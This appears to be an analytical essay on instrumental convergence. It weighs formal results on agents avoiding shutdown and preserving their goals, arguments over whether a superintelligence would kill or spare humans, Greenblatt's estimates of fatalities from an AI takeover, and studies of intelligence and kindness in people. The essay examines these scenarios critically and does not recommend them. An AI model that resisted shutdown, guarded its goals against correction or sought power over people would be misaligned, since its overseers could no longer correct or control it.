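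A defender's best answer is probably to specify which states should count as different. If an agent's goal is about the outside world, every state in Dreamland counts as the same, because nothing changes outside. An agent that controls a factory can bring about many outcomes that such a goal might distinguish, so the defender can make the counting argument again for the factory. But this adds an assumption about what the agent wants, and an agent that cared only about its own internal processes might be content in Dreamland.

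Thorstad's third objection is that we can learn little about what an agent will do by permuting its values. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become a robber. He then adds two more options, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. The four values can now be assigned to the four acts in 24 ways, and in 18 of them the best option is a crime. But having more crimes to choose from hardly makes him more likely to commit one.

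If a superintelligence had learned from reasonably good training to prefer shutdown to harming people, luck alone wouldn't explain that preference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers usually try to choose good rewards, but say it may still be hard to find rewards that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Training leaves some values open. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar (2023), who argue that an agent that has learned one of the many goals compatible with its training is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. For example, suppose training has fixed the value of shutdown at 0.5 for the agent in the corridor. The agent has never met the five other end states, and its values for them are still random numbers between 0 and 1. The chance that at least one of them is worth more to it than shutdown is 1 − 0.5<sup>5</sup>,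 or about 97 per cent. If training had fixed the value of shutdown at 0.9, the chance would fall to 41 per cent, and at 0.99 to 5 per cent.

A lot depends on what an agent learned about shutdown in training, and on whether its values in new situations are anything like random numbers. People's values usually carry over to similar situations, so someone who has learned not to rob old women is usually unwilling to rob old men too.

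### What random desires would favour

Gallow tests the pursuit claim under the assumption most generous to its supporters. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires nobody designed, as if they were drawn at random from all possible desires. No outcome is more likely to please Sia than any other, and how much it likes one outcome is independent of how much it likes the rest.

Suppose first that Sia has to make a single choice. Between any two acts, Gallow proves that it is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more acts, a bias can appear towards those that leave less to chance, at least if Sia's desires follow the same bell curve for every outcome. An act with one certain outcome may turn out to be wonderful or terrible by Sia's standards. The value of a coin toss between two outcomes is the average of two random numbers, so it is more often middling, and a middling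 act rarely wins against several others. The spread of an act's possible values is proportional to

$$\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i p_i^2}$$

where the p<sub>i</sub> are the probabilities of its outcomes. This is 1 for a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss and about 0.32 for ten equally likely outcomes.

The bias needn't be large. In Gallow's illustration with three acts, Sia chooses the act that leaves least to chance with a probability of about 38 per cent, and the others with probabilities of about 33 and 29 per cent. He also proves that if there are n acts, Sia chooses each of them with probability at least 1/2<sup>n−1</sup>, which is 25 per cent for three acts and 12.5 per cent for four. This assumes that Sia can have desires about its own acts as well as their results. For example, a machine that liked calculating digits of pi might not want to interrupt that to conquer the world.

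Gallow sees no reason to think that gaining resources or technology generally leaves less to chance. If Sia made itself more intelligent, it might find its own later choices harder to predict. A plan to exterminate humanity could also depend on how people fought back, which would make the result very uncertain.

He finds two more biases when Sia makes a series of choices. One is towards choices that allow more choices later. As in the corridor example, suppose there are ten prizes, and Sia can take one today or wait for a different one tomorrow. If it cares only about which prize it gets, it takes today's prize only if that is its favourite, so it waits with probability 9/10.

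This bias can lead Sia to risk its own death, so it isn't the same as a desire to survive. Gallow imagines a game in which Sia can either take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a 1-in-6 chance of dying. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. Suppose Sia picks a complete plan at the beginning and sticks to it. Many more plans begin with Russian roulette than with the safe option, so random desires will probably lead it to play. Getting rid of humans might likewise leave Sia with fewer choices, because other agents keep forcing decisions on it.

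The other bias he finds is towards keeping present desires, and here he partly agrees with Bostrom. Suppose Sia can either keep its desires and then choose between two prizes, or change its desires so that it will choose the first prize. There are three possible outcomes, since Sia could get either prize with its desires unchanged, or the first prize with its desires changed. If the values Sia presently assigns to these outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, the best outcome is one with unchanged desires two times out of three, so Sia keeps its desires that often.

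None of these biases makes any particular act likely. People asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will say either. Similarly, Sia might be more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up gardening, yet unlikely to do either.

Gallow's use of his result about pairs of acts is open to a good objection. Suppose Sia has 100 possible plans, and 99 of them begin by gathering tools. Even if Sia is equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, there is a 99 per cent chance that its favourite begins by gathering tools. The bias towards more choices that Gallow himself describes allows for this. In an online discussion, a critic argued that most random goals would lead an agent to gain control early and use it later. Gallow replied that he was "not at all confident" about what random desires would favour in the decision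 the critic had in mind.

The disagreement is therefore largely about what real decisions are like. If resources nearly always open up many more plans than they close off, random desires will usually favour gathering them. Gallow's theorems don't settle how often this happens, because he has no natural way to draw a random decision, though he has one for desires. He thinks careful empirical work on what AI systems are likely to want would tell us more.

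### A problem about timing

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. An agent is instrumentally irrational if it fails to take the means to a goal it has. Suppose a machine wants to make titanium cubes until noon and then drops that goal. After noon it no longer has the goal, so it isn't failing to pursue one of its goals when it doesn't make cubes. They conclude that abandoning the goal isn't instrumentally irrational at any moment.

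The obvious reply is that the mistake happens before noon, while the machine still wants cubes. At that point it should turn down a change of goal for the same reason as the cube-maker that was offered happiness. An agent that cared only about the present moment would have no such reason. The timing problem may be a good objection to the idea that rationality forbids changing goals, but it gives little reason to expect that a machine planning for cubes in the distant future would change its goal.

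### When more power is better

Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises a difficulty for the usefulness claim. The claim is that resources promote many different goals, so it needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. On one common account, an act promotes a goal if it makes success more probable. This requires choosing an alternative to compare the act with, and the answer can depend on that choice. For example, buying a mine may give a paperclip maker a better chance of meeting its target than doing nothing, but a worse chance than renting a factory with the same money.

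Tarsney avoids this difficulty by comparing an agent's whole positions. For each position, he considers every probability distribution over outcomes that the agent could bring about from there. One position gives the agent more power than another if it allows all the same distributions and at least one more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, because it can still do anything it would have done from the weaker one, and for some goals the extra possibilities are better.

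Tarsney gets a stronger result if the extra power extends the agent's possibilities in every direction. Suppose an agent can make any one of three outcomes 60 per cent likely, with the other two equally likely. It then gets the chance to move to a position where it could make any one of them 70 per cent likely, with the rest again split equally. It will want to move unless it likes all three outcomes equally. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power are often useful in roughly this way.

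With some idealisation, Tarsney can also cover survival and information. An agent that survives can always do nothing, which is all it could do if dead, and an agent that learns something for free can always ignore it. Gallow had complained that defining power so that it is useful is easy but uninteresting. Tarsney answers that his results also imply something about what agents will give up, since an agent that gains from more power may accept some risk to get it.

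However, real choices usually involve giving up some possibilities to get others. Tarsney shows why nobody can rank every position by power without knowing more about an agent's goals. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two kinds of power. It can rule out one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. Or it can make one outcome 50 per cent likely, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others.

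An agent that is easy to please might value one outcome at 0 and the rest at 1. Its expected value is 1 if it rules out the bad outcome, but only 5/6 if it makes a good one more likely. An agent that is hard to please might value one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0. Its expected value is 1/3 if it rules out a bad outcome and 1/2 if it makes its favourite more likely. Nobody can say which kind of power a random agent would probably choose without knowing which sort of agent is more common.

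Tarsney thinks this problem matters less if an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with absolute power could bring about any outcome with certainty, so it would do at least as well by its own standards as it could in any other position. He expects such a chance to tempt most agents unless their prospects are already very good or seeking power has very serious drawbacks.

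Suppose absolute power is worth 1 to an agent and failing to get it is worth 0. If a quiet life is worth 0.5, the agent should try for power whenever its chance of success is above 50 per cent, but if a quiet life is worth 0.95, the chance must be above 95 per cent. In a world with many powerful agents, where nobody can get close to absolute power, Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may predict rather little.

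### How far an agent would go

Tarsney's proofs give the usefulness claim good support, at least for power that adds possibilities without taking any away. The pursuit claim has weaker support. Gallow and Turner and colleagues both find a tendency to keep options open, but its strength depends on the agent's goals and the choices it faces. None of these results establishes the disempowerment claim.

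The gap exists partly because one agent's gain in power needn't be another's loss. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza. They all want mushrooms and green peppers, but they are so deferential that they would go along with anyone who suggested something else. Each therefore has absolute power over the pizza. Agents compete for power, at least partly, when they want different things and won't give way, which seems a more realistic description of people and a paperclip maximiser. But Turner and colleagues say they don't yet formally understand when or why seeking power would lead an agent to disempower others.

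An agent might also want power only weakly. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare AI systems with nation-states, which seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors. A state may place at least a modest value on the welfare of people in other states. A superintelligence that valued simpler beings even modestly might similarly stop well short of destroying them, though that wouldn't be enough if it had a great deal to gain.

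A supporter of the disempowerment claim can try to show that engineers will get a machine's values wrong, but Thorstad points out that the error would have to be large. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would have a mistaken goal but would hardly endanger humanity. To be dangerous, a machine would have to care far too little about whether it disempowered humans, or want something else strongly enough to outweigh that concern.

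In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, someone tells such a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it gives everyone tumours so that it can test millions of compounds. Thorstad thinks this is easier to believe of a system that gets its goal as a simple formula than of one that has learned from vast amounts of human writing. When he asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone to speed up its research, it refused and explained why that would be wrong. This is evidence that the model recognised a monstrous plan when asked about it, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable system would do while pursuing its own goal.

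Thorstad also discusses systems that learn the wrong goal. Researchers trained one simple agent to open chests with keys, but it learned to pursue the keys themselves, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He expects such mistakes to become rarer as training covers more situations, and he says that no known example comes close to what would be needed to support the disempowerment claim. But a single superintelligence with a good chance of absolute power might be enough to cause a catastrophe, even if most others had harmless goals. Tarsney says that a 50 per cent chance of the first one seeking power would be "more than enough to worry about". He doesn't claim that the chance is that high, and calculating it would require knowing something about how its makers shaped its goals.

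## Whether simpler beings would be spared because they cost little

A superintelligence might want power, feel nothing for people and find them dull, and still leave them alone because they need so little. Space holds vastly more matter and energy than the Earth does, so a superintelligence might give up almost nothing by sparing the Earth. This argument doesn't rely on kindness or curiosity, so it appeals to people who doubt a superintelligence would have either.

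The Earth's share of the Sun's light shows how small the cost could be. The Sun shines equally in all directions, so by the time its light has travelled a distance d, it has spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. Its share is therefore

$$\frac{\pi R^2}{4\pi d^2} = \frac{R^2}{4d^2} = \frac{(6.37\times 10^{6}\ \text{m})^2}{4\,(1.50\times 10^{11}\ \text{m})^2} \approx 4.5\times 10^{-10}$$

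or about one part in 2.2 billion. Nearly all the rest goes off into space.

### Schmidhuber on space and ants

TelecomTV's *Moonshot* (2017) reports a talk in which Schmidhuber said AIs would realise that most resources are in space, not in the thin film of life on Earth. He expects AIs that set their own goals to go there to build more and bigger AIs, according to organism.earth's *A Masterclass from the Pioneer of Artificial Intelligence*. In Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI*, he describes them spreading across the Milky Way and says this is why he isn't worried. He seems to be unworried partly because he finds the prospect wonderful, but a wonderful prospect could still be unsafe for people.

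He also compared people to ants, telling BCG that people don't kill ants just because people are smarter, and that all the ants on Earth still weigh about as much as all the humans. But Schultheiss, Nooten and colleagues (2022), in *The abundance, biomass, and distribution of ants on Earth*, estimated that the world's 20 quadrillion ants contain about 12 million tonnes of carbon, only a fifth as much as humans do.

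The mistake is understandable. Fayle and Klimes (2022), in *Improving estimates of global ant biomass and abundance*, list earlier estimates of between 5 and 100 million tonnes, many based on a rough 1960 figure for all the world's insects. They think the new estimate by Schultheiss and colleagues is probably too low, because surveys miss many ants in soil and treetops. But Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, put the dry weight of insects and similar animals in soil at about 200 million tonnes, of which ants make up about 10 per cent. Roughly half of dry weight is carbon, so those 20 million tonnes of ants contain about 10 million tonnes of carbon, which agrees fairly well with the Schultheiss estimate.

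Schmidhuber's main point doesn't depend on the exact weight. Ants outnumber people by about 2.5 million to one, so humans clearly haven't wiped them out. But large numbers don't always protect an insect. In the 1870s, Rocky Mountain locusts crossed the American plains in swarms of trillions. Farmers tried hard to kill them and failed, but the species was extinct soon after 1900. The leading explanation is that settlers ploughed and irrigated the river valleys where the locusts laid their eggs, without knowing the effect this would have.

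In the 2017 talk, Schmidhuber said that the Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, and added, "It's not going to stay like that." He presumably meant that AIs would collect the rest. They could do this with a Dyson sphere, a shell of solar collectors around the Sun. If the shell were inside the Earth's orbit, the Earth would go dark unless the builders left a gap.

### Whether a superintelligence would leave a gap

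In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, published in 2024 by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded, Yudkowsky argued that a superintelligence wouldn't spare simpler beings just because it would give up little by doing so. He compares the superintelligence to Bernard Arnault, a businessman worth about $170 billion. By his figures, Earth receives 4.54 × 10<sup>-10</sup> of the Sun's light, and the same share of Arnault's fortune is $77.18. Arnault could easily afford to send you $77, but he probably won't, because he has no particular wish to.

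Arnault would happily pay $77 for something he wanted, as would people with far less money, so Yudkowsky isn't calling him mean. If Arnault gave $77 to one randomly chosen cause after another, his money would run out after about 2.2 billion causes, and there are many more possible causes than that. Similarly, a superintelligence that left a gap in its shell would have slightly less energy for everything it cared about. It would have no reason to leave one for Earth unless it valued something there.

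A superintelligence that did value people wouldn't need a large solar system to keep them alive. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need about 800 billion watts. This is roughly a 200,000th of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. (Crops waste most of the light that falls on them, so feeding people takes much more than this.)

This argument assumes that the superintelligence would want nearly all the sunlight, but an AI whose goal had a natural end might stop long before then. Yudkowsky's simplest reply is that if a company built an AI that went off into the woods with a small solar panel and bothered nobody, the company would consider it a failure and build another. He also expects that training AIs on harder and harder problems will make them try harder. He compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which contests every pawn because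 it searches for winning moves, even though it has no passion for chess.

This is a good reason to expect persistence, but Stockfish persists only until the game ends. A company would pay for an AI that worked tirelessly on a cancer drug, but might be just as pleased if it stopped once the drug worked. Yudkowsky adds that a lazy AI might build a less lazy one to do its work, and the second AI could go much further. That seems possible, though a lazy AI that understood the risk might decide that building such a helper was too much trouble.

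### Harm as a side effect

Soares makes a similar argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*, replying to people who suggest that an indifferent AI would mine asteroids and ignore the Earth. He says the AI could use both, and that it would gain by burning the world's forests as long as they yielded more energy than it took to collect the wood.

A superintelligence might gain very little by burning living things for energy. Soares recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning everything alive on a square metre of land yields about ten times the energy that sunlight delivers to it in a day. A solar collector of the same size would therefore take in as much energy in about ten days. But covering the land with collectors would also kill most of what lived there.

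Taking resources from space could also harm people. *On Eating the Sun* points out that most of the matter within four light years of the Earth is in the Sun, and the next star is about 4.25 light years away. A superintelligence that left Earth to find more resources would therefore start with the star people depend on. Before that, it would probably have to use Earth's mines, factories and power stations to build its first spacecraft, even if it planned to get nearly everything else from space.

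Heat alone could kill people during this early stage. The Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If machines on Earth ran on nuclear fusion and kept doubling their energy use, starting at humanity's present rate of about 20 terawatts, they would release more heat than that after 13 doublings. To shed twice as much heat, a planet's absolute temperature must rise by a factor of 2<sup>1/4</sup>, or about 1.19. Ignoring changes in clouds, ice and water vapour, this would raise the Earth's average surface temperature from 15 °C to about 69 °C.

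On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that people would tend to die "as a side effect" of an AI's use of the world's resources. The locusts died in much the same way, and ants do worse when people turn forest into oil palm plantations. The planters don't want to hurt the ants. They could leave more forest standing, and some do, usually because they or their customers care about the forest or because a law requires it.

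### Humans as possible rivals

Soares gives another reason why people might not be worth keeping. If humans have built one superintelligence, they could build another, which might be a real threat to the first. He thinks it would be easier for the first to get rid of humans than to watch them all forever. Ants have never been able to build anything that could challenge humans, so in this respect people are worse off than ants.

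One commenter replied that several superintelligent guards for every human would use much less energy than the human's body. The AI would already have such machines everywhere for other purposes, so it would only need to make some more. This argument is convincing if the AI has firm control of the world. A weaker AI, still fighting for control, might not have guards to spare and might see killing people as the safer choice.

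### Whether a very slight concern would be enough

The AI researcher Paul Christiano disagreed with Soares in a comment on the same essay. He put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50 per cent, which he called unacceptably high, but he thought Soares was wrong to treat death as nearly certain. He argued that killing people might increase an AI's resources by only one part in a billion, or even a trillion, so even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would be enough for the AI to spare them.

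The main drawback Christiano had in mind was delay. An AI that kept the Earth habitable might have to expand more slowly, and he guessed that this would set it back about a month. If its projects were going to last 10 billion years, a month would be about eight parts in a trillion of that time. But if the AI valued everything 10 per cent less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its projects by about 0.8 per cent, a loss roughly a billion times as large.

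Christiano observed that a trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year. People spend far more than that protecting the environment, sparing creatures they hardly care about, and respecting gods they don't believe in. He thinks a mind with many preferences has many chances to include a little kindness. For example, if a mind has 100 preferences and each independently has a 3 per cent chance of including some concern for weaker beings, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.97<sup>100</sup>, or about 95 per cent.

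But preferences that come from the same training may not be independent, so they could all lack this concern. By the same calculation, a mind with 100 chances to be slightly kind also has as many chances to be slightly cruel, and it might use its trillionth of resources to keep people alive in order to torment them.

Soares answered that he was writing only about an AI with no concern for people at all. He accepted that an AI might well care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans", but expected that it would then build some improved imitation of people. He compared this to humans who set out to preserve nature but might end the suffering of wild animals and change the landscape to suit their own taste, until little of the original was left.

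### What kind of concern people would need

A concern for happiness or for interesting minds might not protect anyone alive now, since an AI could satisfy it by replacing people. Christiano means a concern for the particular weak creatures that happen to exist and for what they want. He thinks people have a little of this concern for cows. They like how cows look, which a better-looking model could satisfy, but they also care slightly about what actual cows want.

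Soares doubts that people have even this much concern for what simpler beings want. He might pay $5 to give all the world's fish what they want, but not if he could spend the same $5 on helping them grow wiser and learn about friendship, which he would prefer. Similarly, an AI could be willing to spend a trillionth of its resources on humans, but not do so because it prefers to spend them on something slightly different.

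Soares also thinks there are many ways to satisfy someone's preferences, and that most of them could end badly. An AI might grant every wish exactly as stated, and only the most careful people might survive the results. It might try to give babies what they want without ever letting them grow up. Working out what people would want after careful thought is much harder, and he sees no reason why an AI's slight concern should take that form.

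Christiano replied that ordinary kindness is less complicated than this. If you try to help some creatures and they plainly hate what you are doing, you try something else. An AI wouldn't need a complete theory of human welfare to notice that people don't want to be killed. This seems right about killing, but it is less reassuring about a series of changes that people would accept one at a time without having chosen the end result.

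After the exchange, Soares slightly raised his estimate of the chance that an AI would keep existing humans and reshape them to suit itself instead of killing them. He thought the argument supported a chance of at least 1 in 1,000, but he wasn't sure what figure he would settle on. Many people wouldn't count being reshaped as being spared.

### Greenblatt's estimates

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by Redwood Research in 2025, Ryan Greenblatt estimates how many people would die if AIs acting against their developers' intentions took over. His figures don't include the chance of a takeover. He expects about half of all people to die in that case and gives a 25 per cent chance of extinction. He counts people as dead if an AI drastically changes their personality without their consent. He describes the notes as low-effort and the subject as very speculative.

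Industrial expansion is the cause of death most relevant to the argument that sparing people would take few resources. For this cause, he starts with an 85 per cent chance that the AIs have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and a 20 per cent chance that a slight motive wouldn't be enough. That gives about a 70 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that there is a slight motive and that it works. After allowing for AIs that care more strongly and for AIs that don't want rapid expansion, he puts the chance that industrial expansion kills a large share of humanity at about 25 per cent, including a 15 per cent chance that it kills everyone.

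He expects most of the other deaths to come from the takeover itself. If industry doesn't cause extinction, he expects the struggle to take and keep power to kill about a quarter of all people, with a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone. He adds a 4 per cent chance of extinction because an AI actively wants people dead or drastically changed. A slight concern for people wouldn't help much in either case. In the first, killing them might greatly improve an AI's chance of winning, and in the second, it might be something the AI strongly wanted.

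An AI with a slight motive to spare simpler beings might also never get round to acting on it. Most people would give a penny to save an earthworm from drying out on the pavement, but hardly anyone checks the pavement after rain. Competition could also make sparing them a greater sacrifice. In *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, Schmidhuber expects many AIs with goals that partly conflict with ours, and says that physical resources will help to decide which of them become dominant. If two AIs are racing to build factories, one of them could lose nearly everything by delaying a month.

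The result depends most on the 85 per cent estimate. Part of that estimate rests on the idea that other powerful beings, such as aliens the AI might meet later, would reward it for keeping people alive. A reader who accepted Greenblatt's general reasoning put the chance of any motive, including this one, at no more than 10 to 15 per cent. Using 15 per cent instead of 85 lowers the chance that a slight motive exists and works from about 70 per cent to about 12. Nobody has evidence to settle which estimate is closer.

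Greenblatt also ranks the ways of sparing people by how much of the AIs' resources each would use. Keeping the Earth as it is would use the most, though probably still less than a billionth. Keeping people in a shelter while the oceans boil would use less, and keeping only computer copies of their minds might use about a trillionth. An AI that cared just enough to choose the shelter would save humans but lose almost every other species, including nearly all the ants.

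### Whether cooperation would protect people

A superintelligence might have a selfish reason to spare people if they were useful to it. Biologists use the term mutualism for a relationship that benefits both species. Humans feed their gut bacteria, which help them digest food. Bees sometimes sting people, but they also pollinate crops, so people who understand pollination have a good reason to protect them. Ethiopian wolves walk freely among gelada monkeys without attacking their young, probably because the monkeys' presence makes rodents easier to catch.

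Supporters of this argument point out that many species live together peacefully or ignore each other. They say that greater ability would help a superintelligence cooperate with people or avoid them as much as it would help it destroy them. But a count of relationships between living species leaves out the species that are already extinct. People also harm species that are useful to them when they have a more urgent need, as when they take antibiotics for an infection and kill many of their useful gut bacteria.

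Usefulness protects a species only while replacing it takes more resources than keeping it. Soares says people keep cows partly because they can't yet turn a cow's atoms into anything more useful. More capable beings can make replacements more easily, and a superintelligence might find humans very easy to replace.

Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect trade even between very unequal partners, because two countries can both gain from trade when one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's hot dog example, Freedonia takes 6 hours to make 10 sausages and 4 hours to make 15 buns, while Sylvania takes 10 hours to make either batch. If each country makes 30 sausages and 30 buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia instead makes 30 extra buns and swaps them for 15 of Sylvania's sausages, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

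The example shows that Freedonia does better by trading with Sylvania than by ignoring it, but not that trading is better than taking Sylvania's land. Suppose a valley feeds a village whose work is worth 1 unit a year to a superintelligence, and machines in the same valley would produce 50 units. The superintelligence would gain more by replacing the villagers than by trading with them. The principle assumes that both sides will go on existing and keep what they have.

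Being useful did not guarantee that horses would be kept. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around the end of the First World War, and about 3 million by 1960. Horses could still pull ploughs as well as ever, but tractors and trucks had made their work worth less than their feed and care, so owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter. For example, if keeping a horse costs $2 a day and its work is worth $3, a farmer keeps it. If a tractor reduces the value of that work to $1, the farmer loses $1 a day by keeping the horse.

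Unlike horses, people can bargain, own property and refuse to work. These abilities could protect them while AIs still needed their help or had much to lose by fighting them, and an agreement made then might last if the AIs came to value keeping it. But an AI that kept the agreement only because it was useful would have less reason to do so as its power grew. After tractors took over the farm work in America, most of the horses that remained were kept because people liked having them.

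## What people and present AI systems show

If intelligence tends to produce the kind of affection that saved some horses after the tractor arrived, more intelligent people should show more of it, and more capable AI systems should treat weaker beings better than less capable systems do. Researchers have tested parts of both predictions.

Studies of people and present AI systems can't show whether an indifferent superintelligence is possible. History includes many brilliant and cruel people, so intelligence doesn't guarantee kindness. The studies can provide evidence on the weaker claim that the two tend to go together in the minds people have been able to study. A strong link would count against the version of orthogonality in which knowing how intelligent a mind is doesn't help predict its goals, but not against the version in which any combination of intelligence and goals is possible.

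Human minds also cover a narrow range. People inherit much the same emotions, and nearly everyone grows up depending on others. Patterns found among people may therefore not hold for a very different kind of mind, just as a formula that estimates people's weight from their height would give a poor estimate for a giraffe.

### Cooperation among equals

In a prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they both defect than if they both cooperate. When the same two people play repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice, because a player who defects in one round may lose the other's cooperation in the next.

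Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016) tested whether intelligence affects how people play such games in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, published in the Journal of Political Economy in 2019. Across all versions of the experiment, 792 people took part, mostly University of Warwick students. In the main version, they took an intelligence test and came back two days later to play for money with others who had similar scores. The researchers didn't say how they had formed the groups, and hardly anyone guessed.

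Each player earned 48 points in a round if both cooperated and 25 if both defected. If only one defected, that player earned 50 and the other 12. After each round there was a 75 per cent chance of another round with the same partner.

Both groups cooperated about equally often at first. With practice, the high scorers came to cooperate 80 to 90 per cent of the time, while the low scorers stayed at about 40 per cent. These figures come from choices people made with real money at stake, not from what they said about themselves.

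The high scorers don't seem to have been kinder, though. In a questionnaire afterwards, they were no more likely than the low scorers to say they cooperated because it was right or because it made them feel nice. When Proto and colleagues cut the chance of another round to 50 per cent, cooperation was low in both groups, apart from one unusual session among the high scorers.

A little arithmetic shows why the chance of another round matters. Suppose you think your partner will either always defect or cooperate until you defect. If you also cooperate until your partner defects, you can expect to earn 67 points more than by always defecting if your partner is the cooperative kind, and 13 fewer if not. Cooperating is therefore worthwhile if the probability p that your partner is cooperative satisfies

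$$p > \frac{13}{13+67} \approx 0.16$$

With a 50 per cent chance of another round, the possible gain falls from 67 points to 21, and p has to be above 13/34, or about 0.38. So cooperating requires more than twice as much confidence in your partner.

The low scorers lost money mostly because they were more likely to defect after a round in which both players had cooperated. Defecting gained them 2 points immediately but put further cooperation at risk. The high scorers were at least as quick to punish a partner who defected. In another game, in which nobody could gain by breaking an agreement, both groups soon cooperated and continued to do so. This suggests that intelligence helped people stick to a profitable plan, which Fox would call instrumental benevolence.

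More encouragingly, when people of mixed ability played together, cooperation rose among everyone, and by the end the more and less intelligent halves were earning similar amounts. Proto and colleagues think this suggests that the more intelligent players weren't exploiting the others and may even have been teaching them.

But those players didn't know how able their partners were. In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues told players about each other's intelligence. Cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell, because the more intelligent players had less trust in less able partners. The researchers also used a game in which two people gain by agreeing on a plan but prefer different plans. The more intelligent players tried to force their preferred plan when the plans paid the two players fairly similar amounts, but gave way when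 the payments were more unequal.

Intelligent people didn't become consistently selfish when they knew a partner was less able, but they did cooperate less in the prisoner's dilemma. Even there, the weaker player could punish the stronger one by defecting. People might be unable to punish a superintelligence, just as an ant can't punish a builder.

### People who stop eating animals

A pig can't reward or punish the person who decides not to eat it, so vegetarianism comes closer to the sort of concern the reassuring argument needs. *IQ in childhood and vegetarianism in adulthood* (Gale, Deary and colleagues, 2007) used a survey that has followed people born in Britain in one week of April 1970. It compared IQ scores at age 10 with diet at age 30 for 8,170 people. Of these, 366 (4.5 per cent) said they were vegetarian, although a third of them also ate fish or chicken.

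The vegetarians had scored about 5 IQ points higher as children. For each extra 15 points of childhood IQ, the odds of being vegetarian at 30 were 1.38 times as high. Starting from the average chance of 4.5 per cent, this corresponds to a rise to about 6.1 per cent.

More intelligent children also tend to get more qualifications and better jobs, and vegetarianism may be more common in the circles they join. When Gale and colleagues allowed for sex, social class and qualifications, the ratio fell from 1.38 to 1.20. If intelligence leads people to study for longer, and studying leads them to think about animals, then allowing for qualifications removes part of the effect of intelligence, and 1.20 is too low. But 1.38 overstates the effect if more intelligent people stop eating meat mainly because their friends at university have.

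A vegetarian diet is unlikely to explain the higher scores, because most of the vegetarians gave up meat years after taking the test. Gale and colleagues had diet information at 16 for about half the group, and only 32 per cent of those who were vegetarian at 30 had already been vegetarian at 16.

The vegetarians' motives are harder to know. The interviewers asked whether people were vegetarian and what they ate, but not whether they wanted to spare animals or look after their hearts. The vegetarians were more likely to work in charities or education, and 50 per cent of them thought the government should redistribute income, compared with 41 per cent of the others. This fits an ethical motive, but Gale and colleagues also suggest that diet may just be one of many tastes that vary with intelligence, like the choice of a newspaper. The nine vegans, who avoided animal products altogether, had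 scored nearly 10 points lower than the other vegetarians. This doesn't support the idea that more intelligent people go further in avoiding animal products, though nine people are far too few to draw conclusions from.

Even with the larger ratio, most intelligent people eat meat. If the ratio holds all the way up the scale, someone with an IQ of 145 has about an 11 per cent chance of being vegetarian. If the same curve continued beyond any known human, the chance would pass 50 per cent at an IQ of about 240. A superintelligence would be even further along the curve, which could be a reason for optimism, but nobody knows whether the curve continues.

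### Cruelty and coldness

Popular fiction has evil geniuses as well as wise and gentle ones. Psychologists have studied whether intelligence is related to the "dark triad" of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people for personal gain). *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* pools the results of 143 studies. None of the three traits had a meaningful relationship with intelligence overall, though the part of psychopathy that covers impulsive and antisocial behaviour had a small negative correlation with it.

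Psychopathy as a whole has a weak negative correlation with intelligence, about −0.07. If both traits follow bell curves, the more intelligent of two people picked at random is also the less psychopathic about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the traits were unrelated.

That overall figure combines two small trends in opposite directions. More intelligent people score slightly higher on the interpersonal side of psychopathy, which includes superficial charm and manipulation, and slightly lower on the emotional side, which includes coldness and lack of guilt. The lower coldness fits the optimistic argument, but we would expect the greater charm if intelligence mainly helped people get what they wanted from others.

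Intelligence also has a slightly stronger negative correlation, about −0.13, with antisocial personality disorder, a diagnosis that depends largely on a history of breaking rules and harming others. More intelligent people may care more about potential victims, or they may be better at foreseeing prison, finding legal ways to make money, or not getting caught. These correlations are averages over studies that disagreed a good deal, so they support only tentative conclusions.

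### Who cares about animals

Caviola and two colleagues (2018) developed a questionnaire to measure speciesism, the view that some beings matter less simply because of their species. People rate their agreement with statements such as "Morally, animals always count for less than humans." They then gave it and several other questionnaires to 242 American adults.

| Trait | Correlation with speciesism |
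|---|---|
| Education | −0.02 |
| Open-minded thinking | −0.17 |
| Support for hierarchy between groups | 0.42 |
| Empathic concern | −0.46 |

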